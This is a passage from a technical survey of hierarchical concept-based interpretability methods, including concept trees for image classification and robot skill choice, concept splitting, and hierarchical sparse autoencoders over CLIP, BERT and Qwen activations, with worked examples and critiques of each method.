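The tree can also give a high score to a feature that the image doesn't show. For a correctly classified belted kingfisher, the strongest concepts included "orange streaks", which the bird in the picture didn't have. A bowling scene activated "colored cue ball markings", which belong to billiards. For the earlier weightlifting picture, which shows a clean and jerk, one of the top concepts was "child-sized cleaning tool", perhaps because of the word "clean".

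A concept can also be present without being one of the most distinctive features. A painted bunting has a blue head and a red breast, but the last step of its path relied on two phrases about green wing feathers.

*Concept Flow Models* attributes such errors to CLIP, which learned to match whole images with whole captions and does not tie a phrase to a particular part of the image. The tree limits which phrases can affect a prediction but doesn't make their scores accurate. To check a phrase's score, one could remove the feature it describes from the image, for example by painting over the barbell, and see whether the score falls.

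### Choosing a robot's next action

In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) train their detectors on yes-or-no labels instead of relying on CLIP similarity. Their tree chooses the next skill for a robot arm, such as opening a microwave or moving an object, and separate controllers carry it out.

A language model proposes the concepts for each task, and the researchers remove any that are ambiguous, redundant or impossible to see. The bread-heating task has 11 concepts, including "microwave door open" and "bread inside microwave". The vision-language model GPT-5.1, used only during training, labels each concept as true or false in sample images. A frozen ResNet-18 turns an image into 512 numbers, from which a small trained layer computes a value between 0 and 1 for each concept. An ordinary decision tree then compares one concept value with a threshold at each node. The tree can also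 use concept values from the previous step, which helps when the same scene calls for different actions at different stages.

Wen and colleagues tested the system on four tasks with a real robot. They measured how much of the correct skill sequence it chose before its first mistake, averaged over five training runs. They compared it with a vision-language model that chose skills directly, a sparse linear model that used the same concept values as the tree, and two concept bottleneck models. The table leaves out the concept bottleneck models, which scored below the sparse linear model on every task, and shows the results with information from the previous step.

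| Task | Vision-language model | Linear model | ConceptTree | Tests per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 43.1% | 100.0% | 94.9% | 3.2 |
| Heating bread | 68.0% | 79.7% | 84.6% | 3.8 |
| Serving cola | 19.6% | 87.3% | 95.1% | 4.1 |
| Making coffee | 5.5% | 18.2% | 37.1% | 5.8 |

The tree performs better than the linear model on the three harder tasks and worse on the easiest. The coffee result is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs is 17 points. The tree's paths are also much easier to read than the linear model, which has about 16 to 19 non-zero weights for each skill.

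Short paths make errors easier to trace. In one case, the bread was already in the microwave, but the tree selected the skill for opening the door instead of closing it. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the node's threshold of 0.578. When the researchers set it to 1, the tree selected the correct skill. To find the faulty concept, their procedure searches for the nearest path that ends in the correct skill, so it can only diagnose a mistake when someone already knows what the correct skill is.

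The thresholds also show that a node's name can be misleading. A value of 0.555 means that, according to the detector, the bread is more likely than not in the microwave, yet the node counts the concept as false. In another tree, the threshold for "cabinet door open" was 0.29, so the node would count a door as open even if the detector's estimated probability was only 30%. The fitting algorithm chose these thresholds because they separated the skills in the training data. Rounding each concept to yes or no before fitting the tree would fix every threshold at 0.5, which would probably reduce accuracy.

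Training the concept layer can also introduce leakage, because a second term in the objective rewards concept values that help predict the skill. On the coffee task, raising that term's weight from 0 to 1 increased the completion rate from 44% to 80%, using the best tree depth for each weight. Wen and colleagues say that a strong skill term helps when stages look alike but can distort the concepts. The gain may therefore come from values that are labeled as concepts but encode the skill. Comparing the detectors' outputs with human labels at each weight would show whether the detectors became less accurate as the robot improved.

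### Describing an image as a path of differences

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, start from a hierarchy that already has names, such as WordNet. They represent each class by the average of its CLIP image embeddings and each group by the average of its children. The concept at each step is the difference between a child $j$ and its parent:

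$$d_j = a_j - a_{\mathrm{parent}(j)}$$

A group directly below the root keeps its own embedding. The differences along a path add up to the class at its end, because every intermediate term cancels:

$$a_{cat} = a_{animal} + (a_{mammal} - a_{animal}) + (a_{cat} - a_{mammal})$$

To describe a new image, the method looks for a path whose vectors, each multiplied by a suitable number, add up to something close to the image's embedding. It works down from the root:

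1. Compare the part of the embedding that the path has not yet explained with the difference vectors of the current node's children.
2. Extend the path with the best-matching children, keeping several versions.
3. Recalculate all the multipliers on each path to fit the embedding as closely as possible.
4. Keep the paths with the smallest unexplained remainder and repeat one level down.

Keeping several paths reduces the risk of following a wrong branch near the root, a problem that also affects hard inference in NBDT. A linear classifier then predicts the class from the multipliers on the best path.

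Nguyen and colleagues first tested the search on artificial data with seven levels, three children per node and 2,187 classes. They then used ImageNet with a 14-level WordNet hierarchy, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 with a hierarchy written by a language model. On all of them, the search recovered the correct path more accurately than a standard method that can pick difference vectors from anywhere in the hierarchy. Its classification accuracy was competitive overall, and it beat the other interpretable methods when there were only a few ImageNet training images per class. The paper plots these results as curves without giving exact scores.

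Part of the search's advantage in recovering paths comes from the fact that, unlike an unrestricted method, it can return only valid paths. A valid path that goes wrong at the last of 14 steps still has 13 correct concepts, or 93%. A fairer comparison is with a simple walk down the same tree that chooses the nearest child at each level, and the search did better than that too.

Because each parent vector is the average of its children's vectors, the differences between the parent and its children sum to zero, and so do the dot products of those differences with the parent. Nguyen and colleagues report that these differences are nearly perpendicular to the parent in CLIP, and take this as support for their geometric model. But averaging alone makes the differences close to perpendicular on average, so the evidence would have to come from how little individual children deviate from perpendicular.

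The other side effect is that when a node has exactly two children, the search as described can't distinguish them at that step. Their difference vectors point in exactly opposite directions, and the search ignores the sign when it measures a match. If cat and dog were the only children of "mammal", adding "cat minus mammal" would explain an image as well as subtracting "dog minus mammal". Allowing only positive multipliers would fix this.

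The difference vectors also need descriptions, since "polar bear minus bear" doesn't describe the difference. Nguyen and colleagues find the ten closest phrases in CLIP's text space and have GPT-5 summarise them. For this vector, the summary was "thick matte white fur blending with snow". The ten phrases included "White cue ball", which suggests that the vector mostly represents whiteness and that the summary made it sound more specific to bears.

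The method depends on having a good hierarchy in advance, a requirement that *CHOQOLATE* (2026) avoids by letting one emerge during training.

### Which model the path explains

Of these four methods, only Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's is meant to explain an existing classifier, so only its tree has to match another model's answers.

The other three build new models on frozen image encoders. As with a retrained NBDT, their paths cover only the last stage of the decision. A path in ConceptTree can show that "bread inside microwave" fell below a threshold, but not why the detector gave the bread such a low value. In the method of Nguyen and colleagues, the path also leaves out the final choice, which the linear classifier makes. The classifier could pick a different class from the one at the end of the path.

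A Concept Flow Model could be adapted to explain another classifier by training it on that classifier's predictions. If it still used CLIP's embeddings, however, it would reproduce those predictions from different information than the classifier used. Using the classifier's own activations would avoid this, but ordinary classifiers have no text encoder to turn phrases into vectors, so the analyst would again need labelled examples to train concept detectors.

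*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) uses an ordinary image network for cases that the named concepts can't handle. Its tree for the 200 bird species in CUB-200 tests 112 concepts and passes some images to Inception v3, which works directly from the pixels. If the tree classifies an image itself, its path fully explains the step from concepts to species. The user knows which images were passed on and gets no explanation for those predictions.

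## Splitting classes and concepts into finer groups

A tree built from class vectors cannot divide a class into finer groups, because it represents each class as a single point. That point summarises the class well only if the class's activations form one cluster. Suppose class A has two equally large sub-clusters, centred at (4, 0) and (0, 4). The centre of A is then (2, 2), where A has no examples.

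| Input | Distance to A's centre | Distance to R's centre | Distance to A's nearest sub-centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 2.83 | 1.80 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 2.83 | 3.91 | 0 |

A classifier that picks the nearest centre misclassifies half of class A as R, including an input at (4, 0). Giving A two centres corrects the error. Dot products give the same result, because the input scores 8 with A's single centre, 12 with R's centre and 16 with one of A's two sub-centres.

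A trained weight row can do better than an average because training adjusts it to separate the classes. The coordinates of A's sub-clusters add up to 4 and those of R's centre to 4.5, so a boundary at 4.25 narrowly separates the two classes. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that a class is a single cluster.

Splitting A also changes the tree. The sub-centre at (4, 0) is 1.80 from R but 5.66 from the other half of A, so agglomerative clustering merges it with R first. A tree with one leaf per class can't show that half of A is closer to R than to the rest of A.

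### One vector per image

Concept vectors trained on labelled pictures have the same weakness. A network may treat nearby and distant cars differently, but a single vector for "car" blends the two. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, point out that a linear separator trained on as few as 50 to 100 images already averages out the smaller sub-concepts. They therefore compute a separate vector, called a local concept embedding, for every image:

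1. Start with an image and a mask that marks the pixels showing the concept.
2. Run the image through the network and record one layer's activation maps. Each map is a coarse grid that shows where one channel of the layer responds.
3. Find one weight per channel so that the weighted sum of the maps, enlarged to the size of the image, reproduces the mask as closely as possible.

If $M_x$ is the mask for image $x$, $P(v;x)$ the enlarged weighted sum and $\mathcal{L}$ the mismatch between them, the image's vector is

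$$v_x = \arg\min_v \; \mathcal{L}\big(P(v;x),\, M_x\big)$$

Each image is now a point, and an analyst can cluster the points. If the network distinguishes cars by distance, the centroids might represent near, mid-distance and distant cars. The analyst can easily check these labels against the masks, because distant cars should cover few pixels.

Mikriukov and colleagues use agglomerative clustering and Gaussian mixture models, which describe the vectors as a set of overlapping clouds. Overlap can reveal confusion between concepts. For example, in one layer of DETR, an object detector, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks partly overlap. Across six networks and three datasets, the local vectors located concepts in images about as well as methods that use one vector per concept.

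If a street scene contains both near and distant cars, its single vector mixes them. Using one vector per car would avoid this but would require labels that outline each car separately. The vector also depends on the background, since its weights separate the cars from the rest of the picture. The researchers consider this an advantage because it exposes a network's reliance on background, but it also means that a cluster of "distant cars" could really be a cluster of cars on motorways.

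### Recovering labels that training left out

The sub-clusters of an ordinary class are hard to check because nobody knows the class's true parts. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, solved this by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five classes with known parts: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. A ResNet-18 trained on the five merged labels reached perfect training accuracy, and its activations underwent neural collapse, forming five tight clusters.

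Inside each cluster, however, the two original classes remained apart. To measure how well, the researchers tried to recover the ten labels:

1. Compress the last-layer activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. Within each merged class, run k-means with two centres, which gives ten clusters in total.
3. Use the cluster memberships as labels and train a linear classifier on the uncompressed activations.
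4. Test this classifier on the CIFAR-10 test images, trying every way of matching clusters to the original classes and keeping the best.

Accuracy exceeded 93%, close to that of the same network trained on all ten labels. Keeping the best match raises the score expected by chance, but not by enough to matter. A classifier that always identified the merged class correctly and split each pair at random would score about 50%.

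The weight matrix of this network has only five rows, so a hierarchy induced from it would have five leaves and would not show the finer distinctions, which remain only as small differences between activations. During training, the activations first moved towards ten clusters and only later towards five. The ten clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs, whereas Zhao and colleagues saw a similar early structure fade in their transformers.

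Yang and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, splitting every CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. The activations again began to form ten clusters, and a fainter version of this pattern remained at the end of training. The final arrangement therefore reflects the labels as well as the images, so an analyst can't assume that every gap between clusters corresponds to a visible difference.

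The 93% was reached under favourable conditions, because the procedure was given the number of classes to look for and the merged pairs had little in common. When the researchers trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, each made of five related classes, the classes within a group separated only partially. Crabs blended with lobsters, and bicycles blended with motorcycles, though both bicycles and motorcycles stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Classes within random groups separated much better. Sub-clusters are therefore easiest to recover when they differ most, and the variants of a natural class may be much harder to find. The effect also depended on the learning rate and on weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and it appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG.

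### Splitting a concept and retraining with its parts

Concept Splitting looks for finer groups within a named concept and then trains a new model to use them. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, start from a concept embedding model, a relative of the concept bottleneck model that represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score. For "contains vegetables", the model computes one vector $e^+$ for the concept's presence, another, $e^-$, for its absence, and a probability $p$ that it is present. It passes on the mixture

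$$e = p\,e^+ + (1-p)\,e^-$$

and a linear layer predicts the final answer from the mixtures for all the concepts. The training labels record only whether there are vegetables, but the vector has room for details such as which vegetables they are.

The clustering version of the method works as follows:

1. Run the training images through several such models, and for each concept keep the images on which the models agree.
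2. Separate the vectors of images that show the concept from those of images that don't.
3. Cluster each set with several different numbers of clusters, and keep the number with the highest silhouette score.
4. Turn each cluster into a new yes-or-no label, which is "yes" only for the images in that cluster.
5. Train a new model on the original concepts and the new labels.

The silhouette score compares a point's average distance to its own cluster, $\alpha$, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, $\beta$:

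$$s = \frac{\beta - \alpha}{\max(\alpha, \beta)}$$

With distances of 1 and 4, the score is 0.75. A single cluster has no neighbour, so it has no score. The rule can therefore be used to compare two clusters with three, but not to decide whether to leave a concept whole. To allow that, one could split a concept only when its score is higher than that of random points with the same overall spread.

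The main version of Concept Splitting replaces clustering with a sparse autoencoder, one of the dictionary-learning networks introduced earlier. For a vector $a$, it computes a list of strengths $f(a)$ and a reconstruction $\hat a$:

$$f(a) = \sigma\big(W_e(a - b)\big), \qquad \hat a = W_d\, f(a) + b$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat a$ as close to $a$ as possible, while the function $\sigma$ sets all but a few entries of $f(a)$ to zero. Each entry is called a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its concept vector. In Concept Splitting, every feature becomes a candidate sub-concept. Several features can be active at once, so a picture of onions and carrots can belong to both sub-concepts, whereas clustering puts it in only one group.

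### Matching sub-concepts to human ones

Many candidates mean nothing to a person. To select useful ones, Hill and colleagues keep a bank of human concepts that they left out of the initial training, such as "contains onions". They pair each bank concept with the candidate that predicts it best, if that candidate's ROC-AUC is above 0.7. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept ranks above a random image without it, and guessing gives 0.5. For yes-or-no labels, it equals the average of the shares of positive images labelled "yes" and negative images labelled "no". A candidate that labels just over 40% of the onion pictures "yes" and every picture without onions "no" passes the threshold.

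Candidates without a match are left out of the new model, so the tests show that some candidates are useful sub-concepts, but not what share are. The tests also rely on the detailed labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. In practice, an analyst would have to look at the images that most strongly activate each candidate and decide which to keep.

The next table shows how well the new model predicts the matched sub-concepts on test images and how the change affects its accuracy on the main task. The control has the same design but no labels for the sub-concepts. MNIST-ADD uses handwritten digits, SHAPES uses simple generated images, and AwA2 uses photographs of animals. PseudoKitchens uses computer-generated images of kitchens, and the model must recognise a recipe from the visible ingredients.

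| Dataset | Control ROC-AUC | Concept Splitting ROC-AUC | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD | 0.86 | 0.93 | 92% | 92% |
| SHAPES | 0.88 | 0.93 | 89% | 87% |
| CUB-200 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 76% | 74% |
| AwA2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 98% | 98% |
| PseudoKitchens | 0.75 | 0.88 | 66% | 65% |

The new labels raise the ROC-AUC by 0.04 to 0.15, and task accuracy falls by at most two points. Part of the high score comes from choosing the best match, since the control reaches at least 0.73 without any sub-concept labels. The clustering version scored higher on CUB-200 (0.90) and slightly lower on PseudoKitchens (0.86), but it used a different matching rule, so the comparison is rough.

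ImageNet has no such bank, so the researchers named its sub-concepts automatically with CLIP and asked 20 people to judge them. Participants agreed that a sub-concept was an example of its parent concept in 67.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% for random words. They agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random images.

Both results are far above the controls, but the controls are easy to beat. For example, a random ImageNet image will rarely show even the parent concept. If the parent is "bird" and the sub-concept is "owl", a harder control would use pictures of other birds. The 67.9% also includes the 7.3% of answers in which the two names were judged to mean the same thing, so the split produced no finer concept. The 38.7% of answers that rejected the image could be due to either the group or its automatic name.

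### Correcting a sub-concept by hand

Finer concepts are useful partly because a person can correct them. If the model overlooks the onions in a picture, the user can set "contains onions" to "yes" and the model updates its answer. On most datasets, correcting discovered sub-concepts raised task accuracy, although some corrections had no effect or lowered it very slightly.

The rule for these corrections assumes that sub-concepts are mutually exclusive. When a user marks one as present, the model sets the probabilities of its siblings to zero, so marking "onions" in a picture that also contains carrots wrongly rules out "carrots". This assumption suits clusters, but not the overlapping features of a sparse autoencoder.

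The new model also estimates a parent's probability partly from its most likely sub-concept:

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p^+ + 1 - p^-\big)$$

Here $p^+$ is the highest probability among the sub-concepts that imply the parent, and $p^-$ is the highest among those that rule it out. The reasoning is that a picture can contain vegetables only if it contains a particular kind of vegetable. But the list of sub-concepts is incomplete. If a picture shows a leek and the list has only onions and carrots as vegetables, $p^+$ may be 0.1. Even if $p^-$ is also 0.1, the probability of vegetables is only 50%.

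### A second level of splitting

*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extends the method to several levels. Its Multi-Level Concept Splitting uses an autoencoder in which each feature has its own smaller list of sub-features, which can be active only when their parent is. "Contains fruit" might split into "apple", and "apple" into "red apple". The design allows any depth, but it has no rule for when to stop, and the researchers tested only two levels of discovered concepts. The new model calculates a parent's probability from the parent's own vectors, so it no longer needs a complete list of children.

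To test the second level, they created PseudoKitchens-2, which has five variants each of apples and potatoes and three of peppers. Some recipes depend on the variant. For example, apple crumble needs one particular kind of apple. The average ROC-AUC on test images was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for variants, and most of the variants in the bank had a match. Task accuracy was 58%, compared with 57% for the model with one discovered level, 59% for the original concept embedding model and 63% for a network without concepts. On the other four datasets, the researchers could check only the first level of sub-concepts because they had no finer labels.

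The autoencoder has 4,096 features with 512 sub-features each, or about 2.1 million possible second-level concepts, and it learns them from at most 10,000 vectors of 16 numbers each. With so many candidates, some could match a human concept by luck. The scores on new test images offer some protection against this, but an analyst without a concept bank would not have that check.

Correcting the discovered concepts was also less reliable than before. Some corrections raised task accuracy and others lowered it, especially on PseudoKitchens-2. Hill and colleagues suspect that the discovered labels are inaccurate or biased. This is plausible because a correction replaces the model's value with the true answer to a human question. If the model's "red apple" concept represents something slightly different, such as apples in bright light, the true answer can cause errors in the layer that takes it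 as input. Corrections to the original broad concepts, which had human labels from the start, worked as well as in the shallower model. A drop in accuracy after a truthful correction is therefore a useful warning that a node's name doesn't fit.

### Trees over a language model's activations

Clustering can also build a hierarchy without class or concept labels. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) used agglomerative clustering with Ward linkage on activations from BERT, an early language model. They clustered about 210,000 word occurrences from news articles into 1,000 groups. Three annotators examined 279 groups from the final layer and found 243 (87.1%) meaningful.

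The annotators also judged whether a group still made sense when merged with its sibling in the tree, which tests the inner nodes as well as the leaves. The merged group made sense in 142 of 187 cases (75.9%). One such merger combined decimal numbers used as percentages with decimal numbers used for amounts of money. The study lacks a control in which annotators judge random pairs of groups. Dalvi and colleagues accepted any linguistic relation, including shared capital letters or word endings, so some random pairs would probably pass too. The researchers also tried using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, but found it unreliable.

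Agglomerative clustering needs memory that grows with the square of the number of points, about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 activations. Splitting clusters from the top down avoids this. A 2026 experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used k-means to group a million activations into 64 clusters. It then split every cluster in two, five times over, which gave 2,048 leaves, and assigned each of nearly 25 million activations to the leaf with the nearest centroid. Each activation also belongs to the larger clusters above its leaf in the tree.

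Walking down the tree instead of comparing all the leaves directly could miss the best leaf, as with hard inference. In the example with classes A and R, walking down the tree sends an input at (4, 0) to R, while comparing all three leaves picks the sub-cluster of A at (4, 0). For the Qwen tree, comparing all the leaves requires computing 2,048 distances, and walking down the tree requires only 74 (64 at the top and two at each of five forks).

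Some of the Qwen splits were easy to interpret. A cluster of nouns divided into physical things and social or abstract ones, and the physical things divided into objects and spaces. A cluster of verbs split less sensibly, with forms of "to be" on both sides. The procedure always made five rounds of splits, whether or not a cluster contained distinct subgroups. Another language model could tell a set of 20 text snippets from one cluster apart from a set of 20 from different clusters about 97% of the time. It did almost as well with the first 64 clusters as with the 2,048 final ones, so the test shows that the groups are coherent but not that the later splits found further distinctions.

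### Why sparse autoencoders lose the parent

Sparse autoencoders can learn both broad and narrow features, but they are trained to use few features at once, which discourages a hierarchy. Suppose one feature responds to female names and another only to "Lily". Both must be active to represent "Lily" fully, unless the "Lily" feature also encodes "female name". The general feature therefore often stops responding to "Lily", which researchers call absorption. In a related problem, feature splitting, the autoencoder learns only narrow features, such as separate ones for commas and question marks, and none for punctuation in general.

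Researchers usually identify parent and child features by checking how often the parent is active when the child is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test isn't enough. One feature in the paper's autoencoder was active on about 20% of all words and word fragments without any clear meaning, and it met this test as the parent of many unrelated features. Another feature responded to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning". Its apparent children included a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was also weakly active on those words.

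They add a requirement that the parent's vector should help to represent the child's concept. They train a linear classifier to detect when the child is active and treat its direction, $d^*$, as the concept's true direction. With $d_p$ and $d_c$ as the vectors of the parent and child features, the score is

$$S = \min\big(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

Suppose the true direction for "Monday" is (0.8, 0.6), the parent "time" points along (1, 0), and the child adds (0, 1). The score is then 0.6. If the parent were perpendicular to the true direction, the score would be at most zero, no matter how often the two features were active together.

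Tree SAE builds both requirements into training. It assigns each child to a parent and switches the child off whenever the parent is inactive. It also trains the upper layers of the tree to reconstruct the activation by themselves before the lower layers refine the result, so a parent has to represent part of its children's meaning. During training, if a child never becomes active, the method moves it to another parent.

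On GPT-2 small, Tree SAE produced more parent-child pairs that met both requirements than three other designs. For this test, the parent's and child's vectors both had to be among the five closest to the concept's true direction. Siblings were active together less than 3% of the time, so they mostly covered different cases. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs still fail the second requirement, and that Tree SAE's rigid structure leaves it with more permanently inactive features than other autoencoders have.

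### Seven requirements for a parent and child

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller list of requirements for a general-to-specific hierarchy. Its example has "tennis" as the parent and "tennis racket" as a child.

| Requirement | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand each concept | Similarity of the images that activate it |
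| Abstractness | The child is more specific than the parent | Whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | The children of one parent belong together | Similarity between the siblings' strongest images |
| Implication | An active child comes with an active parent | Share of the child's activations with the parent active |
| Dominance | The parent is usually at least as strong as the child | Share of joint activations in which this holds |
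| Refinement | An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's activations with a child active |
| Correlation | Parent and children grow stronger together | Rank correlation of their strengths |

The measures need no human labels, which makes them easy to apply but only approximate. For instance, a feature that responds to unrelated images looks "abstract" even if it is just noise. The researchers checked two of the structural measures on ImageNet's class hierarchy. The child was more specific in 94% of parent-child pairs, so that measure does detect a real hierarchy.

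They then tested six kinds of sparse autoencoder on image activations from CLIP and two other models. For five of them, they had to build the hierarchy afterwards by linking two features when the parent was active in at least about 90% of the child's activations, weighted by strength. These links meet the implication requirement almost automatically, so the other requirements are more informative.

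A standard autoencoder trained on CLIP gave a hierarchy containing about a third of its 6,144 features. Child features were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. But parents were often active when none of their children were, and the strengths of parent and child were poorly matched. Grandien and colleagues use the term "soft absorption" for this mismatch, in which the parent stays active but tends to weaken as the child grows stronger.

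The best results came from an autoencoder trained to reconstruct each activation several times with different numbers of active features. It was the only one with many features below the second level of the hierarchy (about 1,150 of its 3,341 linked features). However, children were barely more specific than their parents beyond the first step down. For about 1,700 of its features, more than half of the images that activated either the feature or a sibling activated both. Many of the deeper nodes may therefore be near-copies instead of finer concepts.

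H-SAE, which fixes the tree in advance and gives each parent 16 children, met the implication and refinement requirements by design. Yet its children were hardly ever more specific than their parents, mainly because they had no coherent meaning. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but the images for its children had no clear connection with either. The autoencoder in Multi-Level Concept Splitting has a similar design, so its unmatched sub-features may also lack coherent meaning. An autoencoder that reconstructs its input one feature at a time did even worse. Its features were so rarely active together that the usual rule found no hierarchy in CLIP. With a looser rule, only 3% of its links led to a more specific child, and the parent was active in only 12% of the child's activations.

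Tree SAE was not among the six, so nobody has yet shown how it scores on the full list. The quality of the links also depends on the model that supplies the activations. In the hierarchy from CLIP, "pool" was the parent of both swimming pools and billiard tables. The two look different, but CLIP learned from captions, where the English word "pool" is used for both.

A tree over classes meets some of these requirements easily. Any such tree meets the implication requirement, since every cat belongs to the group "cat or truck". It also meets the refinement requirement, because every image must end at a leaf. Abstractness is easy to satisfy too, because pictures of cats and trucks together are less alike than pictures of cats. Dominance depends on the scoring rule. NBDT's averages can never exceed the best child's score, whereas the logarithm of summed exponentials always exceeds it, even for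 random groups.

Sibling similarity does test the grouping, and so does requiring the parent's vector to point towards the child's concept. In the four-class example, the cat vector has a cosine of 0.98 with the average of cat and dog, but only 0.5 with the average of cat and ship.
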